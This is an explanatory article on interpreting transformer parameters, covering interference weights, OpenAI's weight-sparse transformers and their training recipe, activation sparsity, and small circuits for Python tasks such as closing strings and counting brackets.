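# Weight sparsity and parameter decomposition: two ways to interpret the parameters of transformers

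## Why a transformer's weights are hard to read

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. This computation depends on the network's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training and then kept fixed for every text. Most of them are weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such a network computes its output from its input. Most of this research deals with activations, the numbers the network computes anew for each text. A smaller part deals with the weights themselves, and researchers try to explain them either by training transformers in which almost every weight is zero or by splitting the weights of an ordinary trained model into simple pieces.

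### What the weights do

A transformer's weights are arranged in matrices, grids of numbers that each turn one list of numbers (a vector) into another. Each output is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. For example, the entry in row 3, column 7 sets how much input 7 contributes to output 3. In a dense model, the ordinary kind in which almost no weight is zero, every output of a matrix depends on every input.

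What these matrices act on is the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer then reads the stream through a weight matrix, computes something, and adds its result back in. Since layers only ever add, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

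$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of layer $k$'s two parts, attention and the MLP. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The stream's coordinates are called residual channels. A small model has hundreds of them, and a large one can have tens of thousands.

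The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of neurons, each with one set of weights for reading from the residual stream and another for writing to it. A neuron multiplies every residual channel by a reading weight, sums the products, adds a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function to get its activation. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then adds its writing weights, scaled by the activation, to the stream. In effect, when the stream points far enough in the direction of a neuron's reading weights, the neuron pushes it in the direction of its writing weights.

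Attention heads move information between positions, and each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much the head reads from each position. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the stream at the current position into a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and the key matrix $W_K$ does the same at the current position and every earlier one. The head compares the query with each key by multiplying matching entries and summing, and softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. The other two matrices determine what information the head moves. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts the content to pass on from each position. The head averages these values according to the shares, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes the average into the stream at the current position.

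### Loss, divergence and ablation

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over many positions. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens would have a loss of about 8.32 nats.

The KL divergence compares two sets of predictions with each other, and the true token plays no part in it. Let one model give token $x$ the probability $P(x)$ and the other $Q(x)$. The divergence is the gap between the logarithms of the two, averaged over the vocabulary with each token weighted by $P(x)$:

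$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\bigl[\log P(x) - \log Q(x)\bigr]$$

The KL divergence between two models' predictions is zero when the predictions are identical. A change to a model can leave its average loss the same and still produce a sizeable KL divergence if some predictions improve and others get worse.

Both measures are useful after an ablation, which means removing a part of a model and running it again. Zero ablation sets the part to zero. Mean ablation fixes it at its average value over a large body of text, which often disrupts the model less because the other parts have adapted to values near that average. Researchers use ablation to test a proposed circuit, a part of the model thought to carry out one behaviour. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else, and necessary if ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour.

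### Why a single weight seldom means anything

In a dense model, a single weight might connect residual channel 40 to the input of neuron 212. Explaining what that weight is for requires knowing what the channel represents and what the neuron responds to, and usually neither is simple to describe.

A single channel of the residual stream, such as channel 40, probably doesn't represent anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix attached to it to match, which would change the weights but not the model's behaviour. Similarly, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in an attention head affect the output only through their product, as do $W_V$ and $W_O$, so the individual matrices can change without affecting behaviour as long as these products stay the same.

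Neurons look more promising, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features (directions in its activations that correspond to concepts) than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Space in the residual stream is certainly limited. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the channels by 100 to 1. Still, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when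 a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If someone had found all the true features, they could ignore channels and compute the connection between any two features directly, by multiplying the weights that write the first into the stream by the weights that read the second out of it. This product is called a virtual weight. Superposition distorts virtual weights too. Suppose a stream with two channels has to carry three concepts: chess, French and rainfall. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so say the model spaces them 120 degrees apart. A later neuron detects French by reading along the French direction. When the text is about chess, that neuron still picks up a signal, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −½. The virtual weight from chess to the French neuron is therefore −½, which reflects the shortage of channels rather than any relationship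 in the training text.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They trained a toy network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and then recover them. Ideally, the virtual weights would connect each feature only to itself, but the trained network also had many other connections. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

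Earlier work on a real one-layer model suggested that interference weights are not always small, so discarding small weights would not reliably leave only the real ones. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a messier set of true connections, in which real and interference weights overlap in size. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later used this kind of toy model to test a method that learns to rank weights by importance. Deleting the lowest-ranked weights brought the loss below that of the intact model, which is good evidence that some of those weights were harmful.

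However, overlap between features is not always harmful. Toy models mostly use features that occur independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features tend to occur together, a model can arrange them so that their overlap reinforces the signal. Geometry alone therefore can't identify the useless connections, so researchers have to measure what each weight does on real text.

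### Interference in a trained transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) made that measurement at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 256 residual channels and about 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. To get readable units in place of neurons, they swapped the MLP for a transcoder, a separately trained replacement with 4,096 sparsely active features. They then computed all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

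They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when they ablate it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it, which says how much the weight matters but not whether it matters for the better. For a weight $w$ that feeds the logit of token $j$, effectiveness comes to

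$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the text. The formula makes it plain how a large weight can achieve almost nothing: if $p_j$ is close to zero whenever the source is active, the size of $w$ hardly counts.

The note's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model correctly finishes with "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the logits is for a different ending, "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths through the model lower the logit for "utions" again, and the weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the weights are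 sorted by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rises to second place, behind "T", which is a more common continuation. The weight connects a token directly to a logit, so a badly trained transcoder can't be the cause.

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its usefulness. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights favour the opening bytes of Chinese characters, as one would hope. Another responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights favour Arabic script and don't help. Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude, so keeping only the large weights removes working parts of the model and leaves some of the noise.

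Ranking virtual weights by effectiveness works better, although helpful and harmful weights are still mixed in the middle of the ranking. In a sample of 1,111, only helpful weights remained at the very top, and in each family of weights the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effectiveness of any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights increased the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1.

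The expansion into virtual weights had multiplied the parameter count by about a hundred, so even after this pruning, keeping all of the clearly helpful weights would leave tens of millions of numbers to interpret, for a one-layer model. In a second sample, of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Preserving only 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, which is still more than twice the number of parameters in the original transformer. The note attributes this to tokens and transcoder features being the wrong units, and suggests that the same model might look sparse in better ones. It doesn't propose any such units, and its measurements take too much compute to run in full on frontier models.

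### From activations to weights

The most common response to superposition is to analyse activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, with the aim that each direction stands for one concept. A transcoder similarly uses a few learned features to predict a layer's output from its input, so it describes what the layer does as well as what it contains. These tools have found a very large number of features, many of them far easier to interpret than neurons. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find structure in the activations that the model's own computation does not use. Transcoders come closer to the computation, but they replace it with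 a function of a different form. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to trace an explanation back to the parameters, and so hard to edit the model predictably or foresee its behaviour on unfamiliar text. Transcoders can also be inaccurate. Barez and colleagues report that when transcoders replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

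In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoid the problem by training new models in which almost all weights are exactly zero (about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest). Each neuron then connects to only a few residual channels, so a person can follow its connections one at a time.

Bushnaq and colleagues start instead from an ordinary trained model and write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents. They optimise the subcomponents so that the model needs only a small fraction of them for any given input. Turner and colleagues, however, expect interference to reappear in the virtual weights between subcomponents.

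Researchers often judge such explanations by three criteria. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the original model computes, minimal if few pieces suffice on any one input, and simple if each piece does little enough for a person to understand it.

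## Training a transformer with almost all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues based their models on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most of the models have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels, and read at most 256 tokens at a time. They were trained on Python code generated by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. The training text consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to the full range of Python. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple code would let interesting circuits show up in small models, but they did not test whether it made a difference. The setup is fairly conventional except for an extra operation after every training step, which makes the models sparse.

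### One training step

Each training step starts as usual, with the model predicting the next token throughout a batch of text. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Next, the AdamW optimiser updates every weight. For each one, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the gradient's square, which are known as moments.

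Gao and colleagues then rank the entries of each matrix by absolute value, keep the largest $k$, and set all the others to exactly zero. If $W$ is the matrix before the step and $\Delta W$ is AdamW's update, the new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{TopK}_k\,(W + \Delta W)$$

where $\mathrm{TopK}_k$ stands for this cut. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. Within a matrix the survivors can fall anywhere, so one neuron may keep twenty weights and another only four.

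The set of nonzero weights can change from step to step because the gradients and moments stay dense. A weight's gradient depends on the activation at its input and on how the loss responds to its output, so a weight at zero can still have a nonzero gradient. Suppose the smallest nonzero weight in a matrix has magnitude 0.02. If an update moves a zero weight past that magnitude, it stays, and the smallest weight is set to zero instead. Otherwise, it returns to zero, so it can't grow gradually over many steps. But its moments carry over, so its updates get larger if its gradient keeps the same sign.

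Gao and colleagues tried to save memory by keeping moments only for the most important entries, but training got noticeably worse at every reasonable setting. This is part of why a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model of comparable capability. They also tried replacing the hard cut with a smoother method, which adds a differentiable estimate of the number of nonzero weights to the loss. It did slightly worse than the hard cut at every level of sparsity on a toy language-modelling task.

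Training starts with all weights nonzero. The fraction of nonzero weights then falls linearly to its target over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models) and stays there. This gradual reduction is called annealing. With a target of 1 in 1,000 reached at the halfway point, about half of the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through training, and about 2% are at the 49% mark. The next 1% of training cuts the number of nonzero weights by a factor of about 20.

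The straight-line schedule ends rather abruptly, and a gentler ending seems to help a little. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reimplemented the method almost unchanged for two-layer models of simple English stories. An exponential schedule, which shrinks the fraction of nonzero weights by a constant factor per step, gave slightly lower loss than the straight line. Gao and colleagues report that annealing over a large part of training helps substantially, but that some schedules that finished within the first few steps reached a similar final loss, so it's unclear how long the annealing needs to be.

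### What 1 weight in 1,000 looks like

In a transformer with 2,048 residual channels and 8,192 neurons per MLP layer, the matrix that maps the residual stream to an MLP layer's neurons has 2,048 × 8,192 = 16,777,216 entries. In a dense model, every channel connects to every neuron. If only 1 entry in 1,000 is nonzero, the matrix has about 16,800 nonzero weights, roughly 2 per neuron and 8 per channel. Gao and colleagues apply the same rule to biases (the constants that neurons add) and to token embeddings. At this sparsity, a token's embedding has on average about two nonzero entries out of 2,048.

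These averages come from the rule alone, but Gao and colleagues usually also kept at least four nonzero values in each neuron and attention channel. Applied to this matrix alone, that minimum would require 32,768 nonzero weights, so the nonzero fraction in a matrix of this shape would be closer to 1 in 500.

Many of the models are less sparse. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes neurons with a few dozen connections each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines an OpenAI model with about 99% of its weights at zero. One neuron in that model, which is active mainly on numbers, has nine nonzero input weights.

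Limiting the number of nonzero weights discourages a model from spreading a concept over many channels, because that takes more weights. If a model represented "inside a string" as a pattern across ten channels, each neuron that detects the pattern would need about ten reading weights, and each neuron that produces it would need about ten writing weights. If the concept were on a single channel, a neuron would need only one weight to read it or write it. Using several neurons for one concept also takes more weights, since each neuron needs its own connections.

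Sparsity also removes the freedom to rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. In a weight-sparse model, a typical rotation would mix the channels and make zero weights nonzero, exceeding the limit on nonzero weights. Individual channels are therefore much more natural to interpret than in a dense model.

A transformer normalises the stream before each layer uses it. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average across channels before rescaling and so can make a zero channel nonzero. Gao and colleagues used RMSNorm, which only rescales, so a channel at zero stays at zero.

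### Dead neurons and unstable training

A zeroed weight can become nonzero again only if it has a gradient, and a neuron can lose all of its gradients. The gradient of its reading weights passes through its writing weights, and the gradient of its writing weights is proportional to its activation. If all of these weights and the bias are zero, both gradients are zero and the weights stay at zero.

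Gao and colleagues set the floor of four nonzero values to keep neurons from dying, but many die anyway. Compared with a training run without it, the floor raised the loss and had an unclear effect on interpretability, and they are not sure they would use it again. They suspect it keeps some irrelevant neurons alive, which would make a random sample of neurons look harder to interpret.

Other parts of the recipe matter more. As is common, the learning rate, which scales every update, rises over the first 1% of training and later decays. Gao and colleagues also multiply it by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. This factor grows about 32-fold as the model goes from dense to having 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. Without the factor, annealing brought no benefit. The initial rise in the learning rate was critical for stability at high learning rates, as was gradient clipping,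 which scales the gradient down whenever its root mean square exceeds 1.

Because of a bug, the embeddings, unembedding and biases went from dense to sparse over relatively few steps in the middle of training instead of gradually. Gao and colleagues kept the bug because fixing it made the models very slightly worse in both capability and interpretability.

They also made several smaller changes to the architecture:

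- **A dense table of token pairs.** It has 2,048 × 2,048 entries and adjusts the logits according to the most recent token alone. This lowers the loss, because the sparse weights no longer have to memorise which token tends to follow which.
- **Small attention heads.** Most heads use vectors of 16 numbers. Gao and colleagues had the impression that this made heads more likely to have a single role, at some cost in speed.
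- **Attention sinks, in some models.** A sink is a learned extra term in the softmax that lets a head attend to almost nothing. It made attention circuits cleaner without much effect on the loss.
- **No positional embeddings, in most models.** Leaving out this explicit information about where each token stands was roughly neutral for the loss.

The settings changed over the course of the project, so these ablations are better evidence of whether a choice helped than of how much.

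### The trade-off between capability and interpretability

Gao and colleagues measured capability by pretraining loss, and interpretability by the size of the smallest circuit that could perform each of a set of simple coding tasks. When they held the total number of parameters fixed and set more of them to zero, the loss went up and the circuits got smaller, so the sparser models were less capable but more interpretable.

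When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, its loss fell and its circuits got smaller. Doubling both dimensions of the example matrix, to 4,096 channels and 16,384 neurons, gives it about 67 million entries. If it still keeps 16,800 nonzero weights, each neuron has about one reading weight and each channel about four. The connections are easier to follow, and the wide matrix can still do everything the narrow one could, because it can leave the extra rows and columns at zero.

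Gao and colleagues argue that adding zeros makes a model more capable because the choice of which weights are nonzero itself carries information, on the order of $L_0 \log N$ bits, where $N$ is the total number of parameters. The original example matrix has $2^{24}$ entries, so specifying the position of one nonzero weight takes 24 bits, and listing all the positions takes about 403,000 bits. The doubled matrix has $2^{26}$ entries, so each position takes 26 bits and the full list takes about 436,000. (A more efficient code would need fewer bits, because the order of the list doesn't matter, but the gain would still be about two bits per nonzero weight.) In a fully dense matrix, the positions carry no information because every one is in use.

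This argument only shows that the wider model has more capacity. Training still has to find a good pattern of nonzero weights, and Gao and colleagues think their method could search the possible patterns more efficiently. They also found it hard to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Training on more text generally didn't help either, because it lowered the loss but made the circuits larger.

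Gao and colleagues also measured interpretability by restricting each node in a circuit to two possible values, to test whether it was enough to know that the node was on or off. The results were noisy, but circuits generally tolerated this restriction better when the model had more nonzero weights, the opposite of the result for circuit size. A larger total number of parameters tended to help on both measures, so the case for width looks somewhat more robust than the case for making the weights as sparse as possible.

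### Other kinds of sparsity

People also call mixture-of-experts models sparse, but in a different sense. These models divide their MLP layers into blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Most of the parameters are unused for any one token, but almost all of them are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues count these models as dense. Inside an expert, a neuron usually still connects to every residual channel.

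Routing may still make neurons easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are significantly less polysemantic than in dense models, and notes that each expert handles only a limited set of related tokens. Gao and colleagues would like to combine weight sparsity with routing. They suggest that a model could have more nonzero weights without computing in superposition if it used only some of them on each token.

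Activation sparsity limits how many units are active at once. The active units change from token to token, whereas a zero weight removes a connection on every input. Gao and colleagues combine weight sparsity with mild activation sparsity. They keep the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values and zero the rest, both where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream and at the neurons, queries, keys and values inside the layer. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but too much made it worse. They didn't apply the limit to the residual stream itself. Drori did, and the loss improved slightly.

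As Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser, activations in the residual stream became more concentrated in a few large values, although the training did not directly force this. Sparse weights also let them keep more activations nonzero before the features became polysemantic.

Activation sparsity can be effective on its own. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. In each MLP layer, only the $K$ most active neurons pass on their activations. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, at most 8 of which are active at each token.

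To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 random neurons based on the passages that activated it most. GPT-4o-mini then used only this description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model of the same width scored 0.667, so width alone accounts for little of the difference.

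Here, too, extra width makes up for sparsity. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss with a simple formula, where $M$ is the number of neurons per residual channel:

$$\text{loss} \approx 1.696\; M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

According to this fit, a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs only about 2.3 times the width to reach the same loss. Dead neurons were also a problem in these models. Korznikov and colleagues reinitialised nearly inactive neurons every 1,000 steps, which left 3.5% of neurons dead in the main model but 22.9% in a model twice as wide with the same number of active neurons. Gao and colleagues hope that better ways of reinitialising neurons will help weight-sparse training too.

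The Sparse Transformer's weights are still dense, and each neuron reads from and writes to all 256 residual channels. This makes the model less useful for tracing individual connections, but researchers can use its neurons as known units to test other interpretability tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and checked how well each recovered the neurons' writing weights. The average cosine similarity to the closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, even though the autoencoder had the easier task, since its input was the same output it had to reconstruct.

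They also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the same layer, which has 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones, often with unrelated meanings. For example, one combined neurons for body parts with neurons for expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this mixing, and here the features were learned from text rather than designed by an experimenter.

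## Circuits found in weight-sparse transformers

A transformer with almost all of its weights at zero is still too large to examine in full. The models that Gao and colleagues used to study the trade-off between capability and interpretability have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero parameters. The researchers therefore picked narrow behaviours and looked for the smallest part of a model that could produce each one.

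### Twenty tasks with two possible answers

The researchers wrote 20 tasks by hand. Each consists of a piece of Python code and two candidates for the next token, only one of which is correct. In one of the simplest, the model has to close an unfinished string with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. In another, a variable starts out as either a set or a string, and the model later has to follow its name with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. Other tasks include copying the right variable name in a swap, telling a `for` loop from a `while` loop, and choosing whether to open a file for reading or writing based on its name.

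The prompts come in pairs, with one prompt for each answer. In the quote task, the two prompts differ only in the opening quote mark, so no other text indicates the answer. The token that contains a quote mark can vary with the surrounding text, but an opening bracket followed by a quote mark is always a single token in these models' vocabulary. The task therefore uses strings that open that way, as in `print("`.

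### Learning which nodes to keep

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues prune individual nodes rather than whole layers or attention heads. A node is one neuron, one attention channel (an entry of a query, key or value vector), or one read or write of a residual channel. The smallest possible MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

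Each node $i$ gets a learned number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1. If it is positive, the node stays in the circuit. Otherwise, the node's activation $x_i$ gives way to $\bar{x}_i$, its average over the pretraining text:

$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The same on/off values apply to every token of every prompt, so the method produces one circuit for the whole task. Some other methods produce a separate explanation for each prompt.

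Training adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. With $\lambda$ at 0.0001, for example, a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001 nats.

$m_i$ jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero and can't be used for training. Gao and colleagues therefore use a surrogate gradient. The forward pass uses the true on/off values, but the backward pass replaces the slope of the step with the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. The resulting gradient is biased, but it still indicates which nodes to move towards the threshold.

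After training, a search finds how many nodes the circuit needs to meet a target loss exactly, usually 0.15 nats. That corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token, while an even split between the two candidates would give a loss of 0.69. The pruned models are often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues also fit a scale and a shift to the final logits. They say it's unclear whether this step is principled in general.

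Pruning is also sensitive to its settings. For each combination of model and task, an automatic tuner ran 256 pruning jobs, adjusting the settings as it went. The results were generally poor at first but far better by the end. The effort seems worthwhile, because at every target loss the learned masks gave much smaller circuits than simply keeping the nodes with the largest estimated effect on the task loss.

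Using mean ablation affects which nodes the circuit includes. A common alternative, activation patching, replaces a node's activation with its value on the other prompt of the pair. In the set-or-string task, the variable's name changes from pair to pair but is the same in both prompts of a pair, so patching leaves the name intact and the nodes that copy it look unnecessary. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include those nodes. In early experiments, activation patching made it easier to get good scores, but the circuits were less satisfying to read.

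Mean ablation is still a fairly lenient test. A stricter test replaces each discarded node's value with values it takes on other text, since a node that doesn't matter could take any of them. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass.

### Circuit size compared with a dense model

After pruning, the circuit's edges are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. Gao and colleagues score a model's interpretability by the geometric mean of the number of edges in its circuits across tasks, with fewer edges being better. The geometric mean keeps one very large circuit from dominating the score. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, but an ordinary average of 505.

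They then compared a weight-sparse model with a dense model that had the same pretraining loss, and repeated the pruning for a wide range of target losses. At any given target loss, circuits in the weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller. Circuits could reach arbitrarily low loss, but lower losses required more edges.

Part of this advantage comes from counting edges rather than nodes. In a dense model, five residual channels and five neurons that take input from them always have 25 edges between them, even if most of those weights contribute little. In a weight-sparse model, the same ten nodes might have only six edges. The factor of 16 therefore combines any reduction in nodes with a reduction in edges per node. Both make a circuit easier to trace, but the figure doesn't mean that a dense model uses 16 times as many neurons for the same task.

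The circuits are also smaller than earlier ones. Gao and colleagues cite previous work that built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features and needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. The average circuit in their own comparisons still has hundreds or thousands of edges, too many to take in at a glance.

Pruning directly tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a task. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes, a tiny fraction of the total, and performance on the task collapsed. Ablating larger, more accurate circuits reduced performance slightly more.

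The two tests together are good evidence that pruning finds nodes that matter for the task. They don't establish that the nodes work the same way in the intact model as they do when everything around them is frozen, and *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* presents cases where the nodes work differently. A more demanding check is to work out what each node in a circuit does and test whether that explanation holds for the whole model.

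### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues did this for three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. The string-closing circuit is the cleanest, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses only the first MLP layer (layer 0) and one attention head in layer 10.

Suppose the code so far is `print("hello` and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. The first token, `print`, plays no part. The second, `("`, has an embedding that marks it as a double quote. According to OpenAI, the model uses one residual channel for double quotes and another for single quotes. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels and write their results to two others:

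- Channel 985 is a quote detector. It is positive for both `("` and `('`.
- Channel 460 is a quote-type classifier. It is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.

The circuit then uses no components until layer 10, and the residual stream carries the two values forward at the position of `("`. The tokens of `hello` don't activate the quote detector.

At the last token before the prediction, head 82 in layer 10 attends to the opening quote. Its query is a positive constant, and its key at each position is the value of the quote detector, so the attention score is high at `("` and low everywhere else. If the score were 6 at the quote and 0 at each of 19 other tokens, softmax would give the quote over 95% of the attention. The head's value channel reads the quote-type classifier, so the head outputs a positive number for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote. It writes this number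 to residual channel 83, and the unembedding turns a positive value into a higher logit for `")`.

The total of 12 nodes counts every read and write separately. Six nodes are in the MLP layer (two reads, two neurons and two writes) and six are in the attention head (two reads, a query, a key, a value and a write). Six of the nine edges are in the MLP layer and three are in the attention head. The query has no edge because it comes from a bias.

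Gao and colleagues say they are confident that this is how the model closes strings in the task's prompts. They also checked parts of the explanation on ordinary training text. Fixing the query at a constant everywhere raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while zeroing the output instead raised it by 0.000147. The constant is therefore a good approximation, although the query seems to carry a little more information than the explanation accounts for.

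In a similar check of channel 83, the head's contribution was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero outside strings, even on text unrelated to the task. Gao and colleagues chose this node as an especially clean example, and some of the circuit's other nodes are less specific.

### Counting brackets

In the nesting task, the model has to close a flat list such as `[5, 3, 11` with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. The circuits for this task and for variable types come from a different model, which has about 0.4 billion parameters including the zeros, according to OpenAI's release page, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

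The model first detects open brackets. The embedding of `[` writes to residual channels 759, 826 and 1711, and a value channel of head 125 in layer 2 adds these up. This value channel is active at every `[`.

The same head then averages over the text. Its query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so every position gets the same score and softmax gives every position the same share. If the value channel equals $v$ at each open bracket and zero elsewhere, then after $n$ tokens with $b$ open brackets the head's output is

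$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} v_t = \frac{v\,b}{n}$$

The head writes this to residual channel 1249. Gao and colleagues call the value the list depth, but it is the density of open brackets in the text so far, which correlates with list depth on short, tidy prompts.

Finally, the model has to turn this graded number into a choice between two tokens. Head 80 in layer 4 uses channel 1249 for its query $q$, and it has an attention sink, which can absorb most of the attention. With keys $k_j$ and a sink of size $s$, the share of attention that goes to actual tokens is

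$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q k_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{q k_j}}$$

The share is close to zero in a flat list, where $q k_j$ is far below $s$, and close to one in a nested list, where $q k_j$ is far above $s$. The head therefore works as a threshold and writes a positive value to channel 1079 only in nested lists. This value raises the logit for `]]`.

Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit to describe it this briefly. Attention layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, closely tracking what layer 2 writes there. When they replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's, the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set that contribution to zero. They concluded that layer 3 mostly amplifies the signal, so they removed it and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. They treated the last MLP layer, which reads channel 1079, in much the same way. They note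 that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition, but they think the redundancy is harmless here. They are "reasonably confident" in the explanation.

### Using the circuit to predict failures

If the model averages over brackets, it should be easy to fool with a stray open bracket earlier in the text. Suppose the value at each open bracket is 1, and the threshold between flat and nested is 0.15. A flat list with one bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two in 10 tokens gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if a flat list has a stray bracket in front of it, and the text is 12 tokens in all, the average is 2/12, or about 0.17, and the model wrongly classifies the list as nested.

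Gao and colleagues tried this by putting a code comment, `# Don't get distracted: [`, before a flat list. As predicted, the model closed the list with `]]`.

The average also falls as the text gets longer. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without any new brackets, its value drops from 0.2 to 0.1, the same as for the short flat list. Gao and colleagues therefore gave the unpruned model nested lists of increasing length, up to about 70 elements. The probability of the correct `]]` fell until the model chose `]` instead. The decline closely followed the activation of channel 1249, as expected if dilution is the cause.

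This is stronger evidence than the ablation tests. Pruning selects a circuit for its performance on the task, so good performance there is partly a result of the selection. But the pruning objective doesn't reward a circuit for failing on the same unusual inputs as the full model. The activations of channel 1249 also help rule out the simpler explanation that long lists are just harder.

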